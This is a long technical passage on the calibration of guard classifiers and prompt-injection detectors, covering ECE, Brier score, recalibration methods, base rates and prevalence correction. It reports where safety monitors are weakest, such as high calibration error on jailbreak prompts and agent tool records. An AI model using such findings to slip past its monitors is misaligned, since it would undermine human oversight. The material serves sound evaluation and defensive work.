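| Training method | F1, averaged over topics | ECE_ML, all topics | ECE_ML, common topics | ECE_ML, rare topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cross-entropy | 67.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Double weight for positives | 68.7 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 9.6 |
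| Weight for positives by rarity | 67.2 | 14.8 | 6.3 | 20.4 |
| Extra copies of rare examples | 68.7 | 9.4 | 5.1 | 11.8 |
| Focal loss | 68.7 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 6.3 |

The three methods in the middle give positives, or rare examples, more weight in training than their share of the data. This probably inflates the scores, and the damage is greatest for rare topics. Focal loss reduces the weight of examples that the classifier already classifies correctly with high confidence, and here it improved both F1 and calibration. It doesn't always improve both. When Ullah and colleagues trained Renee with focal loss to choose among 670,091 product labels, the ECE of the top five fell from 15.5% to 11.3%, but the share of correct labels among them fell from 40.5% to 28.8%.

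Language models that write their labels as text were poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no examples. On the RCV1 development set, Llama 3.3 had an ECE_ML of 22.5% without examples and between 7% and 8% when the prompt included similar labelled articles. It made little difference whether the confidence came from token probabilities or from asking the model to state a number.

The results on MIMIC-III show that easy negatives can still lower the average error over labels. PLM-ICD, a classifier built for medical codes, had lower calibration error than the more general BiomedBERT on common codes (9.6% against 14.4%) and moderately frequent ones (14.5% against 16.3%), but its overall error was higher (5.9% against 3.8%). Rare codes make up 89% of the list, and many of them are easy or never predicted, so a classifier can get a near-zero error on them by always scoring them low. A guard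 classifier with many rare categories could appear well calibrated for the same reason, so an operator should check the error of each category before the average.

Small bins are another weakness, because a bin of five predictions counts as much as one of fifty thousand. With standard training, the error for rare topics on RCV1 was 11.2% on the development set, which has an average of four positive examples per rare topic, and 8.3% on the test set, which has about 1,600 per rare topic. Chance may well explain part of that difference. The ranking of the methods seems more robust, because it stayed the same on the test set for all nine combinations of bin number and minimum bin size that the team tried.

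Equal weighting makes errors among flagged messages visible, but the resulting ECE_ML no longer describes the average message in traffic. In the example, 150 of 100,000 messages account for nearly all of it. An operator who reads 0.10 as "scores are typically off by ten percentage points" would be wrong by a factor of 200, and can't use the figure to predict how many attacks the traffic contains. The ordinary ECE does measure calibration error for the average message, though operators rarely need to know that.

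The scheme also doesn't help with attacks that score low. In the example, 60 of the 155 attacks score below 0.5. They share their bins with almost 100,000 harmless messages, and the gap in those bins is at most 0.0002.

This is a bigger problem for guard classifiers than for news topics. In the first section's example, a flagged message had only an 8% chance of being an attack. A well-calibrated classifier that can do no better should score such messages at 0.08, so it would make no positive predictions and the scheme would fall back on equal-count bins. Henning and colleagues allow a split at a different threshold if an operator has chosen one for safety reasons, as long as all classifiers in a comparison use the same one. For a guard classifier, the natural place to split is the threshold at which the system blocks or reviews a message. The operator can do this with the any-category score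 as well as with each category.

### Brier score and log loss

Two older measures need no bins. For scores s_i and labels y_i, which are 1 for a message in the category and 0 otherwise,

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (s_i − y_i)²

log loss = −(1/N) Σ [y_i ln s_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − s_i)].

Log loss is the binary cross-entropy that many classifiers minimise in training. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper scoring rules, which means that only the true probability gives the lowest expected loss. If a message is an attack with probability q and the classifier scores it at s, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (s − q)², which is lowest at s = q.

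The Brier score and log loss treat missed attacks differently. An attack scored at 0.01 adds 0.980 to the Brier score's sum, and one scored at 0.0001 adds 0.9998, so the Brier score hardly distinguishes them. Their log losses are 4.6 and 9.2. Log loss is therefore more informative about the very low scores that a rare category produces, but a few mislabelled messages can dominate it, and a single attack scored at exactly 0 makes it infinite.

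Unlike the ECE, both measures also reflect how well a classifier separates attacks from harmless messages. Silva Filho and colleagues explain how to split each measure into calibration loss, which comes from the distance between each score and the observed share of attacks at that score, and refinement loss, which comes from giving attacks and harmless messages the same score. For the Brier score, these are the averages of (s − y(s))² and y(s)(1 − y(s)), where y(s) is the share of attacks among messages that score s.

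A classifier that scores every attack at 0.60 and every harmless message at 0.40 has a Brier score of 0.16, all of it calibration loss. Recalibration could make it perfect. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a classifier that always outputs 0.001 has a far better Brier score of about 0.001, all of it refinement loss, but it is useless and recalibration cannot improve it. A low Brier score on rare attacks should therefore be compared with the constant classifier's score, which is π(1 − π) at prevalence π. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), a study of classifiers trained on imbalanced data, reports the ECE and the Brier score alongside the AUROC because a change that improves calibration might destroy the ranking.

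If each of the original 1,000 messages is given the mean score of its bin, the Brier score for the 100,000 example messages is 0.00087, which is 44% lower than the constant classifier's 0.00155. Calibration loss accounts for 0.00007 of the 0.00087, so even perfect recalibration of this prompt injection score would remove only about 8% of its Brier loss. Reducing the rest would take a classifier that separates attacks from harmless messages better.

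## How well guard models are calibrated, and what recalibration changes

In published tests on ordinary prompts and responses, the average calibration error of open guard classifiers ranges from about 6% to 29%, and much of it comes from overconfidence. Recalibration means fitting a map from raw scores to better probabilities without retraining the classifier. It can remove much of the error, but mostly when the operator fits the map on messages like the ones the classifier will see.

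### Nine guards on twelve benchmarks

Liu and colleagues computed the expected calibration error (ECE) for nine open guard classifiers. They sorted the verdicts into 15 bins by the classifier's confidence. All nine guards classify responses, and six also classify prompts.

For prompts, the average calibration error ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. For responses, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a classifier released with the HarmBench benchmark. On one set of test prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%.

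Two of the seven prompt benchmarks, SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts, distort these averages because they contain only harmful prompts. Every "unsafe" verdict on them is right and every "safe" verdict is wrong, so a guard that is perfectly calibrated on mixed traffic would still show an error, and one that confidently flags everything would get an ECE near zero. Without these two benchmarks, WildGuard's average rises to 18.1%, and the permissive version of Aegis-Guard has the lowest, at 15.5%. All six guards then lie between 15.5% and 20.7%, so the data hardly separate them.

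The error ranged from 34.9% to 69.3% on prompts that use jailbreak techniques, and from 12.1% to 30.8% on the responses to those prompts. Liu and colleagues suspect that jailbreaks change prompts more than they change responses. The error also varied with the model that wrote the response. Llama Guard's error was 10.5% on responses by Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses by Solar, another open model. Chance may explain part of that gap, since there were only 69 responses by Llama 2 and 45 by Solar.

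Some of the error in classifying responses may come from the prompt. With each response replaced by a single space, Llama Guard 3 gave an average probability of 62.9% that the response was safe after a harmless prompt, but 16.4% after a harmful one.

### General-purpose models on the same items

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) merged seven benchmarks into one test of about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Six general-purpose language models chose between "flag" and "do not flag", and four guard classifiers gave their usual verdicts. The table leaves out the benchmark on everyday morality because guards aren't built for it.

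| Classifier | False-positive rate | Harmful items missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (mean) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% |

WildGuard and Aegis were trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks named after them, which probably makes both look better than they are. On benchmarks without known overlap, the guards' ECE averages 13%, still well below that of the general-purpose models.

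Calibration was a poor guide to decision quality. OLMo-2-7B had one of the two lowest calibration errors among the general-purpose models, 12.7%, but missed 54% of harmful items. Hu also asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. For all six models, these ratings were better calibrated than the token probabilities but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Scoring the text under each class

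Most guards estimate how probable a verdict is, given the text. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built a guard called LLaDA-Guard that estimates how probable the text is, given each verdict:

s = ln P(text | unsafe) − ln P(text | safe).

LLaDA-Guard is built on a model that can fill in hidden words anywhere in a text. It hides about 15% of the tokens, labels the text "unsafe", and measures the probability the model gives to the hidden tokens. It does the same with the label "safe" and averages over three random choices of tokens. If the text is twice as probable under "unsafe" as under "safe", the log of that ratio is s = ln 2 = 0.69, and the score is σ(0.69) = 0.67. This conversion assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common.

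Across seven benchmarks, LLaDA-Guard had an average ECE of 8.75%, compared with 9.51% for Llama Guard 3, 10.91% for WildGuard and 13.84% for the largest Qwen3Guard. The lead over Llama Guard 3 was small, and LLaDA-Guard had the lowest ECE of the 13 guards on only one benchmark.

The team argues that a model which has to account for every token is less likely to react to a single suspicious phrase. One of their experiments supports this. They attached the same safe response first to a harmless prompt and then to a harmful one, 250 times. The harmful prompts raised the share of flagged responses by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. (ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate templates for prompts and responses, barely changed.)

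It is less clear whether the method also causes the better calibration, because the guards differ in their training data and base models. When Lek and colleagues made the same trained model give an ordinary verdict, its average F1 fell from 86.0% to 79.2%. But they report no ECE for that version, and they had trained the model for the method's task, not for giving ordinary verdicts.

### The same guard in different studies

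Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, tested the smallest Qwen3Guard on some of the benchmarks that Lek and colleagues used. The results differ so much that the absolute size of an ECE seems to depend on the test setup as well as the guard (all values in percent):

| Guard and benchmark | Liu and colleagues | Lek and colleagues | Pham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, ToxicChat | 14.5 | 7.7 | – |
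| Llama Guard 3, OpenAI Moderation | 13.9 | 7.1 | – |
| WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation | 33.8 | 20.6 | – |
| WildGuard, BeaverTails | 23.2 | 12.7 | – |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, ToxicChat | – | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, OpenAI Moderation | – | 28.8 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, BeaverTails | – | 10.5 | 2.1 |

Lek and colleagues counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdict as unsafe. Pham and colleagues may have counted it as safe, since they report a much higher F1 on OpenAI's dataset (78.8% against 66.1%), where that choice works better. This can't be the only reason the two papers' results differ, because their F1 values for BeaverTails are almost equal. Prompt templates, sampling and the way of reading the probabilities could also contribute. An operator can't rely on a published ECE and has to measure calibration in the setup that will run.

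Unfamiliar formats raised the expected calibration error (ECE) far more. The smallest Qwen3Guard had an ECE between 2% and 9% on ordinary prompts and responses, but 49% on a benchmark of records of agents using tools, and about 40% on each of two benchmarks that supply their own policy with every input. All six open guards that Pham and colleagues tested on these three benchmarks had an ECE above 30% on at least one. The team couldn't compute an ECE for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.2 because those services didn't return token probabilities.

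### Five recalibration methods

Each method below changes the logit z of the raw score. They differ in how flexible the change is and what data it needs.

| Method | New score | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(z/T) | Labelled messages, to fit T |
| Platt scaling | σ(az + b) | Labelled messages, to fit a and b |
| Isotonic regression | A rising step function of z | Many labelled messages |
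| Contextual calibration | σ(z − z_blank) | One blank input |
| Batch calibration | σ(z − logit of the average score) | Unlabelled messages |

In temperature scaling, the operator picks the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on a set of labelled messages. A T above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. With T = 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91, and the thriller page's score of 0.30 for prompt injection becomes 0.40.

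Platt scaling is logistic regression on the logit. Temperature scaling is the special case without a shift (b = 0), as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. The shift is useful when a classifier's scores are too high overall. With a slope of a = 0.5 and a shift of b = −1, the thriller page's score falls from 0.30 to 0.19.

Isotonic regression sorts the labelled messages by score and fits the best function that never decreases. Suppose four messages score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, and only the second and fourth are attacks. The attack share would fall from 1 at 0.4 to 0 at 0.5, so the method merges those two messages and gives both their average, 0.5. The new scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Isotonic regression can correct an error of almost any shape, but a new score can rest on very little data, as the 1 here rests on a single attack.

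Contextual calibration needs no labels. The operator runs the guard on a blank input, such as a space, and subtracts the resulting logit from every message's logit. This assumes that any preference for one verdict on a blank input is bias, because the input has no content. Batch calibration instead estimates the bias from the average score of many messages.

### How much recalibration helped

Liu and colleagues fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and used it on all the other benchmarks. They had no separate validation data for most of them. For batch calibration, they used each whole test set as the batch. Averaging over the guards gives these ECEs:

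| Method | Prompts (six guards) | Responses (nine guards) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 21.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 20.5% | 19.8% |
| Contextual calibration | 21.5% | 26.4% |
| Batch calibration | 25.7% | 21.4% |

The prompt figure for temperature scaling slightly overstates the improvement because XSTest is one of the seven prompt benchmarks. Even so, the improvement is less than one percentage point for prompts and about 1.4 points for responses.

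Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts because it had the lowest average error for four of the six guards. But that result depends on the two benchmarks that contain only harmful prompts. Without them, contextual calibration lowers the average error for two guards and raises it for the other four.

Contextual calibration treats a blank prompt as neutral, which is doubtful for a guard because a blank prompt really is safe. WildGuard gives a prompt containing only a space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the method adds 5.3 to every prompt's logit for "unsafe", which raises a raw score of 0.01 to 0.67. This cut WildGuard's ECE on the HarmBench prompts from 6.3% to 0.1%, because flagging almost everything is correct there, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's dataset.

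Batch calibration has a similar problem because it always gives a message with the average score a 0.5 probability of being harmful. That may be reasonable for a balanced batch, but nearly every message in production is harmless, so 0.5 would be too high for the average message.

Hu got much better results from temperature scaling, fitting the temperature on a random half of the pooled items and testing on the other half, 20 times over:

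| Model | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 16.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 12.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 19.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 36.8% | 11.8% |

These are general-purpose models, which may be easier to correct than guards. It probably matters more that both halves came from the same seven benchmarks in the same proportions, whereas Liu and colleagues applied a temperature fitted on one benchmark to others.

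Llama-3.1-8B still has the largest error, probably because it is biased as well as overconfident. It flagged 85% of the harmless items. About 52% of its flags were right, compared with about 66% of its decisions not to flag. A single temperature adjusts both kinds of decision in the same way. Platt scaling could adjust them differently, but Hu didn't test it.

A fitted calibration map may also stop working when the prompt changes. When Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag", the share of immoral actions that Gemma-2-9B missed in one benchmark rose from 6% to 46%. There is little reason to trust a temperature fitted before such a change.

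Pham and colleagues tested recalibration under a change of format. They fitted the methods on their own synthetic data and measured the average ECE on the three unfamiliar benchmarks. It was 30.0% without calibration, 18.5% with temperature scaling and 15.3% with contextual calibration. Thermometer, which trains a small extra model to choose the temperature, reached 10.3%. (The F1 of the temperature-scaled model is two points lower on one benchmark, which temperature scaling can't cause, so the rows may come from different training runs.)

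The team's own method did best, at 7.9%, but it changes how the guard is trained. They rewrote each of 1,000 cases as a prompt, a response, a conversation and two kinds of agent record. During training, they penalised the guard when its confidence in one version differed from the average probability it assigned to the correct answer in the others. The penalty was larger for overconfidence than for underconfidence. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training guards to be robust to rewording calibrated them about as well as temperature scaling did.

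There is less evidence on Platt scaling and isotonic regression. *NEXUS* (2026), which describes a safety system for agents that use tools, compares the two on the system's risk score, using only 60 cases to fit them. Platt scaling cut the ECE by a factor of about 6.5, to 1.3%. Isotonic regression had a slightly better Brier score (0.038 against 0.041), but the developers chose Platt scaling because isotonic regression might overfit so few cases. In *Gate AI* (2026), a test of a security detector for language models, isotonic regression lowered the ECE from 0.81% to 0.16%. The Brier score fell only from 0.0158 to 0.0153, so nearly all of that score came from attacks and harmless messages that the detector couldn't tell apart.

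### The trade-off between recall and false positives

None of these methods can help a guard catch more attacks at the same false-positive rate. Each one maps a raw score s to a new score g(s) and never puts a lower raw score above a higher one. Flagging every message with g(s) ≥ t is therefore the same as flagging every message whose raw score lies above some cut-off, so every combination of recall and false-positive rate available after recalibration was also available before it. Isotonic regression can even remove some combinations, because it can give different raw scores the same recalibrated score.

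Temperature scaling also doesn't change any decision at a threshold of 0.5, since z/T is positive exactly when z is. At other thresholds, the operator has to rescale the threshold with the scores to keep the same decisions. With T = 2, a raw threshold of 0.90 becomes 0.75. An operator who kept it at 0.90 would flag only messages with raw scores of about 0.988 or more, and recall could drop sharply.

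All this holds for one score at a time. Suppose one message scores 0.60 for drugs and another scores 0.40 for theft, but labelled data show that a drug score of 0.60 should be 0.10. If an operator ranks messages by their highest category score, recalibration would move the theft message above the drug message. Recalibrating each category separately can therefore improve the trade-off for the combined score, but it can also worsen it if there are too few labelled messages.

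Recalibration can't separate messages with equal scores. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that an e-mail was phishing, and got only 11 different numbers for nearly 40,000 e-mails. They chose thresholds on validation data, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1%. The raw scores, temperature scaling and isotonic regression all gave the same 4.0% false-positive rate and 93.8% recall. A stricter threshold on the same scores gave a 0.8% false-positive rate and 87.5% recall.

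Finer scores require new information from the model. Asking GPT-4o three times per e-mail, with some randomness, and averaging the answers raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105. Recall at a false-positive rate of about 0.5% rose from 28.5% to 73.2%.

### Guards that reason before the verdict

Guards that write out their reasoning first have an extreme version of this problem. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares one such guard, GuardReasoner-VL, with ResponseGuard, which reads the request, the response and any image in a single pass. GuardReasoner-VL put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. At a 1% false positive rate, it kept about a tenth of its recall. ResponseGuard had an ECE of 4.3%, which scaling with a single temperature reduced to 1.5%.

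Suppose that 80% of attacks and 3% of harmless messages score exactly 1. A threshold flags either all of these messages or none of them. An operator who can flag at most 1% of harmless messages would therefore have to flag nothing at that score, or flag a random third of the messages there and catch about 27% of attacks. Some ties may come from rounding, because logits of 20 and 30 both give a probability of 1.000 to three decimals. Storing the logits avoids those ties.

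Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found the same effect within a single model, a version of Llama 3 8B trained for safety classification. Reasoning improved its overall accuracy, but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught 13.8% of harmful texts with reasoning and 40.0% without. They also tracked how the probability of "unsafe" changed as a model reasoned. For one harmless prompt, it rose from 9% to 99%, a score just like that of a real attack.

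Combining the scores from both modes kept most of the advantage of each. Na's results suggest that running the reasoning several times would help less, at least for text. Two independent runs of GuardReasoner-VL disagreed on only 2.5% of text verdicts, so averaging verdicts across runs would still give 0 or 1 for most messages.

### One score and balanced data

Nearly all these measurements concern the safe-or-unsafe score. Liu and colleagues left out harm categories because every guard and dataset defines them differently, and Hu and Lek and colleagues also reduced their benchmarks to two classes. The results therefore don't apply to individual categories, and a temperature fitted to the overall verdict may not suit any of them.

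The ECE in these studies also combines "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, so an operator who acts only on flags can't use it to judge how reliable those flags are.

The other limit is the high prevalence of harmful items in the data. Half of Hu's items are harmful, and ToxicChat, which has the lowest share of harmful prompts among the prompt benchmarks Liu and colleagues used, is still 12.7% harmful. A score calibrated on data that is half harmful will be too high where attacks are rare.

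A temperature fitted on balanced data can leave the scores worse calibrated in production. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are attacks, and a classifier gives nearly all the messages a raw score of 0.001. The raw scores add up to about 100, which matches the number of attacks. With the temperature of 5.7 that Hu fitted for Mistral-7B, each 0.001 becomes 0.23, and the scores add up to about 23,000 predicted attacks.

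## What a change in prevalence does to probabilities and precision

With a temperature fitted on balanced data, the classifier's scores predicted about 23,000 attacks in traffic that contained 100. Subtracting a constant from each score's log-odds, to adjust the prevalence from 50% to 0.1%, removes most of that error. The score of each ordinary message falls from 23% to 0.03%, and the predicted total falls to about 30. The other attacks would have to be among the few messages with higher scores. The same calculation shows how precision changes with prevalence.

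### Precision in odds form

Let π be the prevalence, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. Out of N messages, the classifier flags NπR attacks and N(1 − π)F harmless messages, so

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Dividing the flagged attacks by the flagged harmless messages gives the odds that a flag is right:

precision / (1 − precision) = π/(1 − π) × R/F.

The first factor depends only on the traffic. The second, the likelihood ratio of a flag, depends only on the classifier, its threshold and the kind of messages it classifies. In the first section's example, the ratio is 90.

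Shire and Kim calculated the effect for two small language models they had fine-tuned to detect prompt injections. They kept each detector's recall and false-positive rate fixed and varied the share of attacks. Solving the formula for R/F gives the likelihood ratios in the table.

| Harmless messages per attack | 9 | 99 | 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-FT: precision | 0.893 | 0.431 | 0.070 |
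| DeBERTa-v3-FT: likelihood ratio | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| DistilBERT: precision | 0.813 | 0.284 | 0.038 |
| DistilBERT: likelihood ratio | 39 | 39 | 39 |

A single ratio of about 75 reproduces all three values for DeBERTa-v3-FT, so the detector is no worse in the last column than in the first. On the test data, where 53% of prompts are attacks, the same ratio gives a precision of 98.8%. Precision falls slowly at first, from 98.7% when half of prompts are attacks to 89.3% when 10% are. Once most flags are wrong, precision falls almost in proportion to prevalence.

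The figure of 0.070 is less certain than its three decimals suggest, because the detector flagged only about two dozen of the 1,848 harmless prompts in the test data. At a threshold of 0.5, the 95% interval for its false-positive rate runs from 0.70% to 1.62%. With a recall near 99%, precision at 999:1 could be from about 6% to 12%.

A stricter threshold raises precision, but most flags are still wrong when harmless prompts outnumber attacks 999 to 1. At a false-positive rate of 1%, DeBERTa-v3-FT still caught 98.4% of the injections, which raises the ratio of recall to false-positive rate to 98 and precision to 9%. For half the flags to be right, the ratio would have to be 999. Since recall can't exceed 1, that requires a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. At that rate, a detector would make about two false positives on a test set with 1,848 harmless prompts, so a test set of that size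 is too small to show whether the detector meets the requirement.

An operator can also get production precision by reweighting a test set. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a study of medical classifiers, gives each positive case the weight π_new/π_old and each negative case the weight (1 − π_new)/(1 − π_old). For a balanced test set (π_old = 0.5) and a production prevalence of 0.1% (π_new = 0.001), the weights are 0.002 and 1.998. The balanced test in the first section produced 45,000 true alarms and 500 false ones. After weighting, these become 90 and 999, the same numbers as in the table for 100,000 production messages.

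Computer security had this problem long before guard classifiers. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so the prevalence is 2 in 100,000. A detector that catches every intrusive record and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 reaches a precision of 66%. With a recall of 70%, its precision is 58%. But if the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision drops to about 2% even with perfect recall.

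Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate, not recall, limits what such a detector can do. In the odds formula, improving on a recall of 70% multiplies the odds by at most 1.43, while each tenfold cut in the false-positive rate multiplies them by ten. Axelsson also expected that if precision was low, the person on duty would learn to ignore every alarm, even if there were few enough to investigate. For a guard classifier at a prevalence of 0.1%, a precision of two thirds requires a false-positive rate of 0.05% or less.

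### Moving a score to a new prevalence

A score is evidence in the same way as a flag, so the formula has a version for probabilities. For a message x, Bayes' rule gives

odds(attack | x) = π/(1 − π) × P(x | attack)/P(x | harmless).

Suppose that only the prevalence changes between training and production. Attacks look the same as before, and so do harmless messages. Statisticians call this prior shift or label shift. The last factor is then the same in both places, and dividing the production odds by the training odds cancels it:

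new odds = old odds × [π_new/(1 − π_new)] / [π_old/(1 − π_old)].

In logits, the correction is a constant that we add to every score:

new logit = old logit + logit(π_new) − logit(π_old).

From a training prevalence of 50% to a production prevalence of 0.1%, the constant is −6.91, which divides the odds by 999.

| Score at 50% prevalence | Odds | Odds at 0.1% prevalence | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
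| 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.00043 | 0.04% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.0090 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.099 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 10 | 91% |

A message whose raw score equals the training prevalence gets a corrected probability equal to the production prevalence, because such a score contains no evidence either way. All the high probabilities in the corrected column come from raw scores above 0.99, so rounding is a serious problem. If a service returns two decimals, "1.00" covers all raw scores from 0.995 upwards, and their corrected values range from 17% to nearly 100%.

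Even a perfectly calibrated classifier needs the correction when prevalence changes. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) gives an example in which the best possible classifier is perfectly calibrated on balanced data, but its probabilities are wrong once the share of one class rises from 50% to 80%. The correction also holds for a whole bin of scores, so an operator who trusts observed frequencies more than raw scores can measure the share of attacks in each bin on labelled data and apply the formula to that share.

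Flores and colleagues split the correction into two steps. They first divide the score's odds by the training odds, which produces the score the message would have if attacks and harmless messages were equally common. They then multiply by the production odds to get the final probability. A developer with many customers could publish the neutral score from the first step and leave the second to each operator, who knows more about its own traffic.

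Adding harmless messages to a dataset produces prior shift only if they include the same proportion of confusing ones as the existing harmless messages. In the invented calibration test, adding 99,000 harmless messages that were easy to classify lowered the prevalence of attacks from 15.5% to 0.155%, but attacks still made up 75% of the messages with the highest scores. Under prior shift, that share would have fallen to 2.5%.

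### Undersampled training data

Developers of fraud detectors often create the gap in prevalence themselves. Because fraud is so rare, they keep every fraudulent transaction and discard most legitimate ones before training, which is called undersampling. *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues, 2015) examines how this affects the probabilities.

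Let β be the share of legitimate transactions that the developer keeps. Among transactions that look alike, the frauds all remain and the legitimate ones shrink by the factor β. If the true probability of fraud is p, a classifier trained on the smaller dataset learns

p_s = p / (p + β(1 − p)),

and solving for p gives the correction

p = βp_s / (βp_s − p_s + 1).

This formula is equivalent to the logit formula, because multiplying the odds by β adds ln β to the logit. The developer knows β exactly, so neither prevalence has to be estimated, provided that production traffic resembles the full dataset.

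The dataset-sharing site OpenML hosts a card payment dataset whose users are asked to cite this work. It contains 284,807 transactions from two days in September 2013, of which 492 (0.172%) are frauds. Balancing it would mean keeping one in 578 legitimate transactions. A score of 0.90 from a classifier trained on the balanced data would correspond to a true fraud probability of 1.5%.

Undersampling doesn't bias the ranking, but as with temperature scaling, the threshold has to change with the scores. In the card data, a threshold of 0.5 before the correction becomes 0.0017 after it.

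The derivation assumes that whether an example is kept depends only on its class. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi state this condition in *When is Undersampling Effective in Unbalanced Classification Tasks?*. Developers of guard classifiers often violate it. For example, Ant Group's training data for prompt injection included many harmless messages written to resemble attacks, so its harmless examples are not a random sample of harmless traffic, and no single β describes them.

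Class weights and repeated examples have the same effect as undersampling. If the training penalty counts each attack twice, the classifier learns odds that are twice as high, and a true probability of 0.30 becomes 0.46. The correction must use the weighted share of attacks as the "old prevalence", and an operator can't work out that share from the size of the dataset alone.

Throwing away data also makes a classifier noisier, and no correction brings the lost information back. The same paper on when undersampling is effective shows that it can improve the ranking anyway. Undersampling stretches the differences between low probabilities, by up to a factor of 1/β, and squeezes those between high ones. Two transactions are less likely to swap places if the stretching outweighs the added noise, which happens when

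β / (p + β(1 − p))² > √(ν_s/ν),

where ν and ν_s are the variances of the estimates without and with undersampling. In the balanced card data, the stretching affects transactions with a true probability below about 4%.

In a simulation with 5% positives and training sets of 1,000 examples, the condition held for 89% of the test points. Balancing the data raised the rank correlation between estimated and true probabilities at those points from 0.30 to 0.75, where 1 means both put the points in the same order. With 25% positives, the condition held for only 66% of the points, and balancing lowered the correlation at the others from 0.90 to 0.87. The condition is hard to use in practice because it depends on the true probability, which the classifier is meant to estimate.

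Better ranking doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with Calibrated Probabilities* (Correa Bahnsen, Stojanovic and colleagues, 2014) used data from a large European card processor and chose decisions by their expected loss. Using the full dataset gave significantly better results than undersampling, and calibrating the probabilities reduced fraud losses. Expected loss depends on the size of the probabilities, not just their order, so this result fits the simulation.

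Some developers skip the formula and fit Platt scaling to data with the original prevalence. *Using Platt's Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* describes the uncorrected predictions as severely biased and examines the limits of this remedy. The correction derived above is linear in the logit, so Platt scaling can reproduce it exactly only if its input is the logit of the score rather than the score itself.

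### One correction per category

Axelsson noted that intrusion detection isn't really a yes-or-no problem, since there are several kinds of intrusion and a detector can respond to the wrong one. For a guard classifier, each category has its own prevalence, and each may change by a different factor. Suppose that the classifier that scored the thriller page had the following training data and now faces the following traffic:

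| | Prompt injection | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Training prevalence | 20% | 10% |
| Production prevalence | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| Added to the logit | −6.21 | −4.30 |
| Corrected score | 0.09% | 0.15% |

The order of the two categories reverses. The injection score is somewhat above its training prevalence, which multiplies the odds of an injection by 1.7. The self-harm score equals its training prevalence, so it leaves the odds of self-harm unchanged. But self-harm is three times as common as injection in this traffic, which outweighs the factor of 1.7.

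Like recalibration, the correction keeps the order of messages within a category but can change which category scores highest for a message. A reviewer who sees only the top category would see the thriller page labeled as a possible injection before the correction and as a possible self-harm message after it.

These corrected scores are only approximate. The formula for self-harm assumes that messages *without* self-harm look the same in production as in training. Up to 22% of those messages were prompt injections in the training data, but almost none are in production. The group has changed from a mixture of harmless messages and other harms to almost entirely harmless messages. An uncertain self-harm score may reflect the possibility that the message contains one of those other harms, which are now rare.

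### Reweighting label combinations

The exact correction treats every combination of labels as a class of its own. With two categories, there are four combinations: neither, only the first, only the second, and both. Let c stand for one combination. If messages with the same combination look the same in training and production, Bayes' rule gives

P_new(c | x) = w(c) P_old(c | x) / Σ_d w(d) P_old(d | x), with w(c) = π_new(c)/π_old(c),

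where the sum runs over all combinations d. We multiply the old probability of each combination by its new prevalence over its old one, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, use the same formula for tasks with exclusive classes. The new score for a category is the sum over all combinations that contain it, and the any-category probability is 1 minus the new probability of "none".

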